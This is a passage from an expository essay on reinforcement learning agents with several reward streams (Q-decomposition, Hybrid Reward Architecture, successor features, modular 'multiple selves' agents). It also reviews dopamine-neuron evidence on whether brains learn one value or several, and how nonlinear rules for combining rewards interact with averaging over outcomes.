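Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a fix for the double counting in which each subagent has its own reward and its own learning process. Each subagent sends its predictions for every available action to a central arbitrator, which adds them up and picks the action with the highest total. They prefer this to designs in which subagents only recommend an action, because those designs can miss the best compromise when it is no subagent's first choice.

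They found that the result depends on which algorithm the subagents use. With Q-learning, the agent as a whole can end up with a worse policy than it could have had. With Sarsa, another standard algorithm, it reaches the best policy for the summed reward. Sarsa's update differs in one term:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action that the whole agent actually takes next. If the rat leaves room A by the food exit, the food learner records 10 for the room and the water learner records 0. If it uses each exit half the time, both predictions stay near 5. In both cases the total is about 10, so the rat correctly prefers room C.

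The cure works because the subagents' predictions now all assume the same future behaviour, so the arbitrator can safely add them up.

But Sarsa also led the hungry rat to predict no water in room A. Russell and Zimdars' result concerns agents whose rewards stay the same. If the weights change, the sum of the old predictions still gives the correct value, under the new weights, of continuing the old policy. By a theorem of Richard Bellman's, an agent that picks the best action according to those values will do at least as well as if it had kept to that policy, but it may not do as well as it could. The thirsty rat's old policy was to enter room A and leave by the food exit, which yields no water. Going to room B gets it 6, but it could have had 10.

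A third possibility is to predict what would happen if the agent moved at random. A rat that picked exits by tossing a coin would get an average of 5 food and 5 water in room A. These predictions don't depend on past hunger, and they too are safe to add up. But they undervalue room A, since a thirsty rat would choose the exit that leads to water.

| What the predictions for room A assume | Food | Water | A or C, equal needs | A or B, thirst only |
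|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rat acts as it did when hungry | 10 | 0 | C (right) | B (wrong) |
| Each learner has sole control | 10 | 10 | A (wrong) | A (right) |
| The rat chooses exits at random | 5 | 5 | C (right) | B (wrong) |

No row is right in both columns. All three kinds of rat use the same combination rule and weights, but they choose differently because they base their predictions on different assumptions about the future.

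### Ms. Pac-Man in 2017

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known agent of this type. The architecture splits a reward into parts that add up to the original. It usually has one neural network with a separate output, or head, for each part, and it adds these outputs together to choose an action.

Van Seijen and colleagues split the reward because each part tends to depend on only a few features of the situation, which makes it easier to learn. Flexibility wasn't their goal, since the weights in this work never change with need. They knew that adding up Q-learning predictions wouldn't generally give the best policy, but they accepted a good one in exchange for faster learning.

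Their first test was a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible places for fruit. In each episode, five of them held a fruit worth 1 point, and the agent had up to 300 steps to eat all five. The version with separate rewards had one head per place. They compared it with DQN, a widely used deep-learning version of Q-learning, using an identical network so that only the training signal differed.

Separate rewards gave clearly better results. The usual Q-learning target worked best for the ordinary agent, but for the agent with ten heads, predictions of what a random walker would collect worked better than predictions that assumed sole control. This surprised van Seijen and colleagues, since acting on the values of random behaviour sounds barely better than acting randomly. It works because a random walker is more likely to reach a fruit soon when it starts near one, so an agent that always moves to where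 a random walker would do better will usually end up at a fruit. Assuming sole control can cause the kind of deadlock that *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* describes, in which fruits on opposite sides of the grid are both treated as the next one the agent will collect.

Van Seijen and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs, so that each head received only the agent's position and whether there was a fruit at the location assigned to that head. The agent with separate rewards improved further, while the ordinary agent did worse on the restructured network.

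They then turned to Ms. Pac-Man, one of the harder Atari games for learning agents at the time. The agent learned close to 1,800 separate predictions, each of how readily a randomly moving Ms. Pac-Man would reach one location in a maze. Whenever an object occupied a location, the agent multiplied that location's prediction by a number for the type of object: 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for an edible ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous ghost. It then added up the results.

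A handful of numbers chosen by the programmers entirely determine how the agent trades points against danger. The learned part contains no information about whether ghosts are bad or fruit is good.

With the first way of combining the predictions, the agent improved quickly to about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets were left, their combined value was too small to outweigh the predicted danger from ghosts, so the agent became less able to finish a level as it got better at predicting ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by changing only how the agent combined its learned predictions. They rescaled the total for everything that earns points to between 0 and 1, however many pellets remained, and cut the ghost multiplier to −10.

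When every game began in the same way, the final version scored 25,304 points, compared with a human score of 15,693 and a previous best of 6,673 for learning agents. When games began from random moments in a human's play, it scored 23,770, compared with a human score of 15,375 and a previous best of 2,251. It needed about 150 million frames of play, while a conventional agent trained in the same study needed 800 million.

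These scores were impressive for 2017, but they don't measure what separate values add, because the agent also received the position of every object, a points value for each object type, and two extra heads that encouraged it to explore. Without any exploration it performed very poorly. Van Seijen and colleagues gave the conventional agent the object positions too, and its score rose only slightly, from 2,168 to 2,423, but they didn't give it the other advantages.

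The more famous score of 999,990 points, the most the game can display, came from a version with another addition: it recorded the actions that had got it through a level without losing a life and repeated them whenever it met the same level. This works only if the game always unfolds the same way, and van Seijen and colleagues present it as exploiting a weakness in the fixed-start test. The score is not evidence about whether an agent should have one value or many.

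### Keeping more than one policy

Unlike the approaches above, successor features help the hungry rat that becomes thirsty. Byrnes's readers recommended this method to him. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues developed it at DeepMind and described it in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

A successor feature predicts how much of some measurable feature of the world, such as food or water, the agent will encounter if it follows a particular policy. The agent weights these predictions and adds them up, as in Reward Bases, and the method so far has the same limitation. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the current policy helps determine which sequences of events the features summarise.

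The new step is to keep several policies, each with its own set of predictions. Suppose that the rat stores one set for the policy it followed while hungry and another for the policy it followed while thirsty. When it has to choose, it works out the weighted total for each action under each stored policy, and gives the action the highest of these totals:

value of action a = max over policies j of Σ mᵢ Qᵢʲ(s, a)

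The mᵢ are the rat's current drive weights, and Qᵢʲ is its prediction of reward i if it takes action a now and follows policy j afterwards. The rat's stored predictions for room A are 10 food and 0 water under the hungry policy, and 0 food and 10 water under the thirsty one.

When only thirst counts, room A's totals are 0 and 10. The rat uses the larger total, which is higher than room B's 6. When both needs count equally, room A's totals are both 10, which is lower than room C's 14. The rat now makes the right choice in both cases. It adds up the values within each imagined future before taking the maximum, so it never combines the food from one future with the water from another.

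Barreto and colleagues prove that if the predictions are accurate, an agent choosing in this way immediately does at least as well under the new weights as it would by following any one of its stored policies. If the predicted totals can be wrong by up to ε, the agent may fall short of its best stored policy by up to 2ε / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the shortfall could be as much as 2 units of reward. They report that the method significantly outperformed the alternatives on a series of navigation tasks and on a simulated robot arm.

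An agent can do at least as well as its stored policies and still miss the best option. Suppose room A gains a third exit, with 8 units of food and 8 of water. The hungry policy still takes the food exit and the thirsty policy still takes the water exit, so neither set of predictions reflects the new exit. When the rat is equally hungry and thirsty, it still values room A at 10 and goes to room C for 14, although room A now offers 16. To choose room A, it would need a third policy, learned when it was both hungry and thirsty. Barreto and colleagues' second theorem is roughly that an agent should do well on a task if it has already learned a similar one. For the rat, that means having learned in a similar bodily state.

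An animal short of salt for the first time has no policy learned in a similar state. It can still approach a lever that is followed directly by salt, because it has no decision to make between the lever and the salt. It would have more trouble if getting the salt required a choice that it had always made the other way. This is another reason to expect an instant switch for salt that is about to arrive but not for salt several decisions away. It does not depend on Byrnes's assumption that bodily predictions fade faster than the valence guess.

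Byrnes had rejected the idea of giving an AI several policies, partly because he saw no obvious way to blend them. Barreto and colleagues' rule avoids blending by using, for each option, whichever stored policy would do best from there. Byrnes also objected that several policies would take too many resources, and this objection still applies because the agent needs a prediction for every pairing of reward and policy. With 300 innate signals and 10 policies, it would have to learn 3,000 predictions for each action.

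Even if a designer doesn't supply the weights, an agent can work them out from the features it observes and the total reward it receives. Suppose that 2 units of food and 3 of water bring a reward of 13, and that 3 of food and 2 of water bring a reward of 12. Only one pair of weights fits both meals, 2 for food and 3 for water. Real rewards are noisier, but Barreto and colleagues note that finding the weights is an ordinary statistical fitting problem. The agent learns the weights separately from its predictions, so it can replace either without changing the other.

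Some newer work controls an agent by changing the weights. *Strategy Masking* (2025) trains an agent to predict a vector in which some entries give the expected value of particular behaviours. A user can hide some of these entries, during training or afterwards, when the agent makes decisions, which amounts to setting their weights to zero. If the remaining predictions assume that the agent will keep acting as it did in training, then hiding an entry afterwards could make the agent, like the thirsty rat, avoid a room because of what it used to do there.

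### The "multiple selves" experiments

The agents described so far used separate learners for speed or flexibility. Dulberg and colleagues asked whether separate learners would also help an agent manage several bodily needs at once. They published their first results in 2022 and a fuller article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, in 2023.

In the 2022 experiments, an agent moved around a grid that contained four resources, concentrated in the corners. It could see only its own square and the eight around it. It had four internal levels, such as blood sugar, each of which rose when the agent was near the matching resource and otherwise fell by 0.004 per step. Each level started at 0.5, and the ideal was 5. Staying in one corner would raise one level while the other three fell, so the agent had to keep moving. It had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to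 learn.

One type of agent had a single DQN, which learned from a reward for reducing the agent's overall distance from the four ideal levels. The other type had four DQNs, each rewarded only for improving its own level. Every learner received the same inputs, including all four internal levels. To make the comparison fair, Dulberg and colleagues gave both types about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total. They also set the discount rate for both to 0.5, which worked best for the single learner.

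The modular agent added up its four learners' predictions for each of the four directions, without weights, and moved in the direction with the highest total. The learners did not compete for control or vote. Under the earlier distinction between senses of "one value", these "selves" learn many values, but the agent chooses between actions using one total for each.

The clearest difference was in exploration. Agents of this kind normally begin by acting at random, then gradually do so less often. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this random phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner did better with longer phases, while the modular agent matched or beat the best single learners with almost no random phase.

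They suggest that each learner's behavior helps the others explore. When hunger dominates and the agent goes to the food corner, the learner for water receives data from a part of the grid where it would never have led the agent, so exploitation for one need also serves as exploration for another. This was a hypothesis in 2022. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* reports that later analysis supported it and also pointed to how efficiently modular agents represent their situation. In the 2023 simulations, modular agents also coped better as the number of needs grew.

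The modular agent in the 2022 experiments also reached its ideal levels sooner, while the single learner overshot them before settling. Halfway through, Dulberg and colleagues froze one internal level at 20, which no agent had experienced before. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single learner didn't and showed no clear recovery.

This last result is weaker evidence for separate learners than it seems, because the two types of agent also differed in their rewards. The single learner's reward came from a formula that gives most weight to whichever need is furthest from its ideal, and a level frozen at 20 is 15 units away. Suppose that only one of the other levels is off its ideal, by 1 unit, and the agent reduces that gap to 0.9. The formula would have given a reward of 0.19 for this before the freeze, but afterwards it gives less than 0.001. The matching module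 in the other agent still gets 0.19. So the single learner may have neglected its other needs because it was hardly rewarded for them any more. In that case, the fault lay in how the designers combined the rewards, not in having one learner.

The formulas also weight shortfalls differently from the beginning. If one level is 4 units short and another is 2 units short, a small improvement to the worse one earns the single learner 8 times as much reward as the same improvement to the other. For the modular agent, it earns twice as much. A fairer test would reward the single learner with the plain sum of what the four modules receive. If the modular agent still explored and recovered better, the advantage would have to come from separate learning.

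Double counting had little chance to harm the modular agent in this set-up, even though each of its learners uses a form of Q-learning and so calculates values as if it had sole control. With a discount rate of 0.5, a reward five steps away counts for only about 3% of its value, so the predictions barely extend far enough to conflict. The agent could also visit one corner after another, whereas taking one of room A's exits rules out the others. Modular agents might do much worse if they planned further ahead in places where one choice rules out another.

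The grid also contained nothing dangerous. An agent driven into unfamiliar places by one need will learn a lot about them, which is fine if the only risk is a wasted trip. In *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, Mahajan (2025) studied agents that combine several value functions to explore cautiously, and found a tradeoff between safety and efficiency. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review of models of bodily need, describes the "multiple selves" result favorably but claims only that modularity seems to improve efficiency in complex environments.

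Unlike Reward Bases, the modular agent has a combination rule with no drive weights that rise with hunger. Instead, each learner receives the current internal levels as part of its input and has to learn how they affect value. How needs trade off against each other therefore depends mostly on the formula that computes each module's reward, and the learners pick this up through experience, much as Byrnes's valence guess is trained by the Steering Subsystem. So the agent might not pass the test that Robinson and Berridge's rats passed on the first try, even though it has a separate learner for every need.

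## Whether brain recordings show one value signal or several

Recordings from single neurons test what an animal learns more directly than its behaviour does. If the brain learns one overall value, the neurons that correct its predictions should respond alike to food and drink that the animal wants equally. If it learns a separate prediction for each reward, some of these neurons should respond more to surprises about food and others to surprises about drink.

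Most of the evidence comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine. Dopamine changes the strength of connections in the striatum, where many theories locate the learned values.

### Dopamine and subjective value

*A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) sets out the standard account. Dopamine neurons fire a short burst when a reward is better than predicted, fire less than usual when it is worse, and don't respond when it arrives exactly as predicted. The same drop of juice can therefore excite a neuron when the animal expected less and inhibit it when the animal expected more. If the juice comes late, firing dips when the animal expected it and rises when it arrives. This pattern closely matches the prediction error in temporal-difference learning.

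The signal also seems to drive learning. Monkeys and rodents repeat an action if researchers stimulate their dopamine neurons after it, and rodents avoid an option if researchers inhibit those neurons when they choose it.

Schultz argues that dopamine neurons measure a reward by how much the animal wants it, not by its physical size. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) inferred from two monkeys' gambles how much they valued each amount of juice. The monkeys sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were large, so an extra 0.15 ml mattered most in the middle of the range. The dopamine neurons also responded most strongly to the extra juice there.

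That experiment compared different amounts of one reward. Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*, compared different juices, safe and risky options and, in one monkey, juice and banana. The monkeys' choices were consistent enough to place all the options on one scale, and the dopamine responses followed that scale. The type of reward affected the neurons only to the extent that it affected the monkeys' choices. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, a review, reports that dopamine responses also shrink when a reward is delayed or when something tastes bitter. This is what one would expect if the brain converts everything into a single measure of value before it learns.

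In these experiments, the value of an option was an average over many choices. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, two monkeys bid for rewards, which gave a separate measure of value on every trial. The responses of 268 probable dopamine neurons followed this value from trial to trial. But the analysis focused on cues for three sizes of reward, so it doesn't show that food and drink are valued on a common scale.

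### Nineteen neurons, juice and banana

An average over many neurons can follow a common scale even if the individual neurons don't. Suppose a monkey values a portion of juice and a portion of banana equally. One neuron fires 15 extra spikes per second for the juice and 5 for the banana, and another does the reverse, so their average is 10 for both.

Reward Bases predicts this kind of variety because it has a separate prediction error for each type of reward. To look for it, Millidge and colleagues, including Lak, reanalysed Lak's recordings. They used only the 19 neurons from the one monkey that had worked for both juice and banana. They knew of no other published recordings of individual dopamine neurons made while cues predicted different types of reward.

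The monkey had learned five pictures, each of which stood for a different reward: 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 ml of juice, or 0.3 or 1.5 g of banana. It first chose between pairs of pictures, and its choices showed how much it valued each reward. Then the pictures appeared one at a time, and the reward followed 1.5 seconds later. Millidge and colleagues counted each neuron's spikes between 150 and 500 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

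The monkey's two favourite rewards were the largest amounts of juice and banana, so a neuron that signalled errors in overall value should have fired more than usual for both. But one neuron's firing depended on the amount of juice and hardly at all on the amount of banana, and it dropped below its resting rate when the picture predicted 1.5 g of banana. This makes sense if the neuron was signalling errors about juice, since a picture that predicts only banana means less juice than expected.

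A second neuron distinguished large from small portions of banana more sharply than it distinguished amounts of juice. A third followed the monkey's preferences, whatever the reward. Lak and colleagues recorded this third neuron on the same day as the juice neuron, so a day-to-day change in the monkey's tastes can't explain the difference between the two.

If all the neurons carried one signal, those that responded strongly to the largest juice should also have responded strongly to the largest banana. Across the 19 neurons, the correlation between the two responses was close to zero and slightly negative. Millidge and colleagues then randomly shuffled the trials for these two pictures 1,000 times. Every shuffle gave a higher correlation than the real data (p < 0.001).

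They also fitted an equation to each neuron:

spikes = b₀ + b₁R + b₂IR

R is the subjective value of the reward, and I is +1 for juice and −1 for banana. If b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1, each unit of value adds 5 spikes for juice and 3 for banana. In a neuron that encodes value in a common currency, b₂ is zero.

The estimate of b₁ was positive in all 19 neurons, so they all responded to value. In 7 of them, b₂ was significantly different from zero, which means the type of reward also affected their response. Millidge and colleagues used a threshold of p < 0.05 for each neuron without correcting for the number of tests, so about one of the 19 should have passed by chance. When they shuffled the labels "juice" and "banana" 1,000 times, they never found seven or more significant neurons (p < 0.001).

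The neurons seem to have been responding to rewards rather than to particular pictures. An equation with a separate response for each of the five pictures described the firing less well than one based on rewards, once Millidge and colleagues allowed for its extra parameters. The neurons' preferences were also stable, correlating strongly between the first and second halves of the trials.

Millidge and colleagues call the result preliminary and say it needs checking in more animals. The shuffles make chance an unlikely explanation for these 19 neurons, but they can't show that the result would hold in other monkeys. The result bears on whether dopamine neurons carry separate errors, but it doesn't test whether the brain weights separate predictions by current need, because no one changed the monkey's hunger or thirst between recordings.

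Lak's original conclusion still partly holds, since every neuron did respond to value. The reanalysis is harder to reconcile with *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a review that says the prediction error response varies across neurons "in only a single scalar parameter". Describing a neuron that adds 5 spikes per unit of value for juice and 3 for banana takes two parameters.

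### Can mixed signals train separate predictions?

Most of the 19 neurons seemed to respond to a mixture of prediction errors for juice and banana. This counts against the simplest form of Reward Bases, in which each dopamine neuron signals errors for only one reward, but the brain could still learn to predict each reward separately.

Suppose neuron A signals 0.8 times the juice error plus 0.2 times the banana error, while neuron B uses weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If the juice is better than expected by 10, A signals 8 and B signals 4. If the banana is better than expected by 10, A signals 2 and B signals 6. A circuit that receives both signals can distinguish a juice error from a banana error. Millidge and colleagues simulated a network with random mixtures like these. When only juice was needed, the network's output came close to the correct value for each juice picture and to zero for the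 banana pictures. The reverse happened when only banana was needed.

Anatomy seems a problem for this idea, because dopamine fibres branch so widely that many researchers have thought of dopamine as a broadcast to the whole striatum. Millidge and colleagues reply that one dopamine neuron's fibres reach on average only 2.7% of the striatum on its side of the brain, and that the dopamine is probably concentrated enough to have an effect only within about a thousandth of a millimetre of its release site.

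Wärnberg and Kumar (2023), in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, tested whether such a blurred signal could still carry several errors at once. Their simulated network practised a four-dimensional movement 5,000 times. When every neuron in its striatum received the same dopamine signal, the network did no better than one whose striatum didn't learn. It learned considerably better when different neurons received different mixtures of the errors, but this advantage disappeared if the dopamine spread so far that all the mixtures became the same. The errors were about movement, not types of reward, so the simulation shows only that the anatomy doesn't rule out a vector signal.

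### Food, water and flies

Other mammal studies suggest that dopamine neurons specialise. Millidge and colleagues cite one in which researchers put food or water directly into animals' stomachs. Separate groups of dopamine neurons increased their background firing in response to each, and a neuron's response to one didn't predict its response to the other. Another study found that distinct but overlapping groups of dopamine neurons respond to food and to social rewards.

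Background firing changes slowly, so the activity of the neurons in the stomach study may have reflected the state of the body rather than a prediction error. Millidge and colleagues see their own result as an extension, because the monkey's neurons responded within half a second to pictures that predicted a reward.

The division is clearest in the compartments of the fruit fly's learning centre, the mushroom body. Some dopamine neurons there respond to sugar, others to water, courtship or something harmful, and they connect mostly with output neurons in the same compartment. Millidge and colleagues think this fits the simplest form of their model almost exactly.

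However, separate teaching signals could still train a single value. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, simulated a mushroom body with 20 dopamine neurons. In their first set of tasks, they optimised its wiring to produce one number for how attractive or aversive an odour was, without specifying what each dopamine neuron should signal. The dopamine neurons came to respond to different things, and the reward prediction error appeared as a pattern across the whole group. The simulation does not show whether the real fly's sugar and water neurons also train a single value.

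### One reward, many features

Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, encountered the same puzzle in mice. According to The Transmitter, his collaborator Ben Engelhard brought him confusing dopamine recordings from a complex task, and Daw first advised him to fit them to the standard reward prediction error model.

Engelhard and his colleagues recorded 303 dopamine neurons in 20 mice. Each mouse ran down a virtual corridor with towers on both sides, then earned water if it turned towards the side with more towers. During the run, some neurons responded to the mouse's position, others to the direction it was facing or to towers on one side. When the water arrived, the neurons responded much more similarly.

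Daw and his collaborators explain this with a feature-specific model, in which the neurons differ because they receive different information about the situation. The mouse learns one value, which is a sum of contributions from many features:

V(s) = Σ wⱼ φⱼ(s)

Here φⱼ is the strength of feature j, such as the number of towers on the left, and wⱼ is how much reward the mouse has learned to expect from it. Each dopamine neuron receives one feature's contribution and an equal share of the reward:

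δⱼ = r/N + γ wⱼφⱼ(s′) − wⱼφⱼ(s)

N is the number of features. The important difference from Reward Bases is in the first term. All the neurons in the feature-specific model receive the same reward, whatever it consists of, whereas a food neuron in Reward Bases receives only food reward.

Suppose γ is 1 and the mouse uses two features, left towers and distance travelled, which contribute 2 and 3 to its prediction. A new tower on the left raises the first contribution to 4, so the left-tower neuron signals an error of +2 and the distance neuron signals 0. Then a reward of 10 arrives, split equally between the two neurons, and the trial ends. The left-tower neuron signals 5 − 4 = 1, and the distance neuron signals 5 − 3 = 2. These add up to 3, the ordinary prediction error for a mouse that expected 7 and got 10. The neurons responded differently during the run and both signalled a positive error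 at the reward, even though the mouse had only one reward and one value.

Differences among dopamine neurons are therefore not enough to show that an animal has several values. Byrnes stopped using such differences as evidence after Daw's correction.

A neuron that responds to left towers might just be detecting them, with no prediction involved. To check, Daw and his collaborators compared responses to left towers when the left side already had more towers and when it had fewer. Another left tower makes the mouse more likely to choose correctly in the first case, but makes the choice harder in the second. The neurons responded much more strongly in the first case, as expected if they signal errors in predicted reward.

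Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, found that dopamine responses differed between mice before the mice had received any reward in the task. From the first time striped patterns appeared, dopamine fibres in one part of the striatum responded to patterns on the opposite side of the mouse's view. Mice with stronger responses later learned more about patterns on that side, and artificially stimulating the fibres improved performance on those patterns. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues say this is consistent with the feature-specific model, although the signal might instead come from a visual area of the midbrain.

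They also suggest that the brain may have several specialised learning circuits instead of one global error signal. Each circuit would handle part of what the animal sees, so one for the left side and another for the right could both learn about the same sugar water.

The feature-specific model can also explain the monkey's juice and banana neurons. If some inputs signal "juice is coming" and others signal "banana is coming", the neurons that receive them will respond more to the value of one reward than the other. The monkey could still be learning a single value from a single reward. Comparing responses to individual pictures doesn't rule this out, because two of the pictures share the feature "banana is coming".

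Millidge and colleagues measured responses only after the pictures, when both models allow neurons to differ. The models disagree about how neurons should respond when the reward arrives. The mouse recordings don't settle this either, because water was the only reward, and neurons that all respond to water might respond differently to food.

### Dopamine when hunger changes

Dopamine can also reflect a change in need before the animal has had a chance to relearn. Millidge and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats pressed one lever for food and another for sugar. Before some sessions, the rats ate as much as they wanted of one reward but had none of the other. On the first trial afterwards, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens was lower when the lever for the reward they had eaten came out than when the other lever did. The rats hadn't yet received that reward from its lever since eating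 their fill.

As with the salt lever, a single stored value can't explain this. Reward Bases can if need also scales the prediction errors, though Millidge and colleagues chose the drive weights to fit the data. The feature-specific model could also explain it if hunger were one of its features and the rats had already learned how hunger affects the value of each reward. The data don't help decide between these two models because they show total dopamine in one region, not the activity of separate neurons.

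Unexpected extra food or sugar also raised dopamine more when the rats wanted that reward. If the brain scales each reward's prediction error by need before it reaches the dopamine neurons, their sum will follow the animal's preferences even if the errors are separate. Lak and colleagues' finding that dopamine follows subjective value is therefore compatible with a vector of errors weighted by need.

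### Errors about things other than value

Some recordings show dopamine neurons responding when the value of a reward hasn't obviously changed. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave rats either a different number of drops or a different flavour than they expected. Dopamine neurons fired more for extra drops and for a new flavour. If the rats liked both flavours equally, the change in flavour would have produced no error in overall value. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (2019) reports that groups of dopamine neurons also carry information about what was unexpected.

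This is evidence against dopamine as a pure value signal, but not for several values, because a rat might predict "chocolate flavour" as a fact about the world, the way it predicts that a lever will come out of the wall, without treating chocolate as a separate good.

Prediction errors about particular features also occur outside the dopamine system. *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits* reports them in neurons in four areas of the monkey cortex and striatum. On average, they appeared shortly after more general prediction errors, and they appeared earliest in the anterior cingulate cortex. They concerned features of the objects the monkeys were looking at, so they too could help an animal learn a single value.

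In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call the original form of the prediction-error theory "probably too simple". The challenges they list are dopamine responses to sights and movements, the gradual rise of dopamine as animals approach a reward, and dopamine's influence on the choice of action. They argue that a more general idea of prediction error can account for at least some of these findings.

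More recent experiments support the theory's core. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) is a commentary on work by Qian, Burrell and colleagues, who changed how reliably a cue signalled a reward. When mice in one condition also began to receive water without the odour that had predicted it, they gradually licked less in response to the odour. The commentary concludes that dopamine tracked errors relative to the mice's beliefs about the task, in line with temporal-difference learning. But a study with one reward can't distinguish a single prediction error from one entry in a vector of prediction errors.

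### Does the brain compute value at all?

Hayden and Niv argued in 2021 against the idea that the brain computes economic value in a common currency. This disagreement is more fundamental than the one between Reward Bases and the feature-specific model, because both models use learned values of some kind.

An animal could learn a policy directly, without such values, by strengthening actions that worked and weakening those that didn't. Its choices might still be consistent. A researcher could then calculate values from the choices and find neurons whose firing matched them, even though the neurons were signalling how strongly the animal was inclined to act.

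Some apparent value signals may also be statistical accidents. Learned values and the firing of many neurons both change slowly over a session, and two slowly changing quantities often look related when they aren't. Millidge and colleagues note that one study questioned earlier reports of value signals in the striatum because of correlations over time in the data. Later work still found value signals after correcting for these correlations.

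The monkey experiments provide some of the best evidence on the other side. Schultz reports that the monkeys' choices were transitive and continuous, meaning that they traded amount smoothly against probability. An animal with a strict order of priorities wouldn't do this. In the experiment by Stauffer and colleagues, the values calculated from one set of gambles also predicted the monkeys' choices in new ones. The dopamine responses had the same pattern of steep and flat regions as those values, which a simple ranking would not have.

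This is good evidence that dopamine carries a quantity and not just an order of preference, but it is weaker evidence about how the monkeys chose. The dopamine signal could train a policy that selects actions without comparing values, as in the software agents that MacGlashan and colleagues built. The brain would then have a common currency for learning but not necessarily for choice.

### What would favour a vector

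Recordings at the moment of reward would be more informative than further recordings of responses to cues. Researchers could give a monkey juice and banana that it values equally and compare the same neurons' responses under different expectations.

Suppose a portion of juice and a portion of banana are each worth 10, and the monkey has learned that a picture means juice. In Reward Bases, a neuron that signals only juice errors gives 10 − 10 = 0 if juice arrives and 0 − 10 = −10 if banana arrives. A neuron that signals only banana errors gives 0 if juice arrives and +10 if banana arrives. In the feature-specific model with two features, the neuron that receives "juice is coming" gives 5 − 10 = −5 and the other gives 5 − 0 = +5. Both figures are the same whichever reward arrives, because the rewards have equal value.

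| Test | One reward, different features | Separate reward predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Equally valued juice or banana arrives without warning | Each neuron responds equally to both | Some neurons respond more to juice, others to banana |
| Banana replaces expected juice of equal value | Same responses as when the juice arrives | Juice neurons fall and banana neurons rise |
| New pictures predict the same rewards | Preferences may change if they depended on the old pictures | Preferences for juice or banana remain |

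The taste of banana could complicate the first two tests, because taste is a feature. If a neuron that receives information about taste responds before the brain registers the reward, it could be mistaken for a banana neuron. Putting the rewards directly into the stomach, as in the study of food and water, would avoid this, but the body would respond too slowly for researchers to time an error precisely.

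An intervention could be more decisive. Researchers could repeatedly show a new picture to an animal that is both thirsty and hungry, each time stimulating only the neurons that respond to drink. If those neurons train a separate prediction of drink, the picture should later attract the animal when it is thirsty but not when it is only hungry. If they help to train one overall value, the picture should attract the animal in either state. The animal would have to be both thirsty and hungry during training because it might otherwise learn that the picture is good only in the state it was in when it first saw it.

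## Combination rules that are not weighted sums

Reward Bases, the feature-specific model of dopamine and nearly all the software agents described so far combine rewards or predictions by adding them, sometimes with weights. If the weights are fixed, the agent gets the same result whether it adds before or after averaging over the possible outcomes. With other rules, the order can change what the agent chooses. Byrnes suggests that an AI might use one such rule, judging an option by the lowest of its separate values.

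### A gamble and a sure thing

Suppose a rat's well-being depends only on its less satisfied need, so it values each outcome by the smaller of the food and water amounts. One lever gives either 10 units of food and no water or 10 units of water and no food, with equal probability. Another always gives 3 units of each.

Like the passage that offered the same two outcomes, the gamble scores 5 if the rat applies its rule to average predictions, but 0 if it applies the rule to each outcome before averaging. The sure lever scores 3 either way, so the rat gambles only if it averages first.

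In research on agents with several objectives, averaging first and then combining gives the scalarised expected return (SER), while combining first and then averaging gives the expected scalarised return (ESR). *AETDICE* (2026) explains that the two criteria differ because averaging and combining do not commute when the rule is nonlinear.

The rat that gambles couldn't fix the problem by learning more about each need. Suppose a third lever gives 10 units of both food and water half the time and nothing otherwise. The food learner and the water learner each get 10 units half the time from this lever, just as they do from the gamble. But the third lever has an ESR of 5, and the gamble has an ESR of 0. To tell them apart, the rat has to learn which amounts arrive together, and no rule can recover that from separate predictions.

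Combining whole plans can go wrong in a similar way. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, imagine a rat with two routes to a big cheese. One detours to a small blue cheese and the other to a small pink cheese. If the rat averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones.

### One outing or a thousand

*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends ESR when someone benefits from a single use of a policy, and SER when they benefit from many uses. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient who will have a treatment once and cares about their own outcome, not the average patient's. A company that edits many videos every day can reasonably care about its average speed and power use.

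For a rat, the answer depends on how long its body can store food and water. If it can pool what it gets from several presses, the rule should apply to the pooled amounts. Over two presses, the gamble gives 10 of each half the time and only one of the two the other half, so the smaller total averages 5, while the sure lever gives 6. Over four presses, the gamble's smaller total is 20 in 6 cases out of 16, 10 in 8 cases and 0 in 2 cases. That averages 12.5, so the gamble is now better than the sure lever, which gives 12. Over 1,000 presses, the gamble's smaller total averages about 4.9 per press, close to the 5 obtained by averaging food and water separately.

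So combining average predictions suits an animal with large reserves, and combining each outcome first suits one that may die of thirst tonight.

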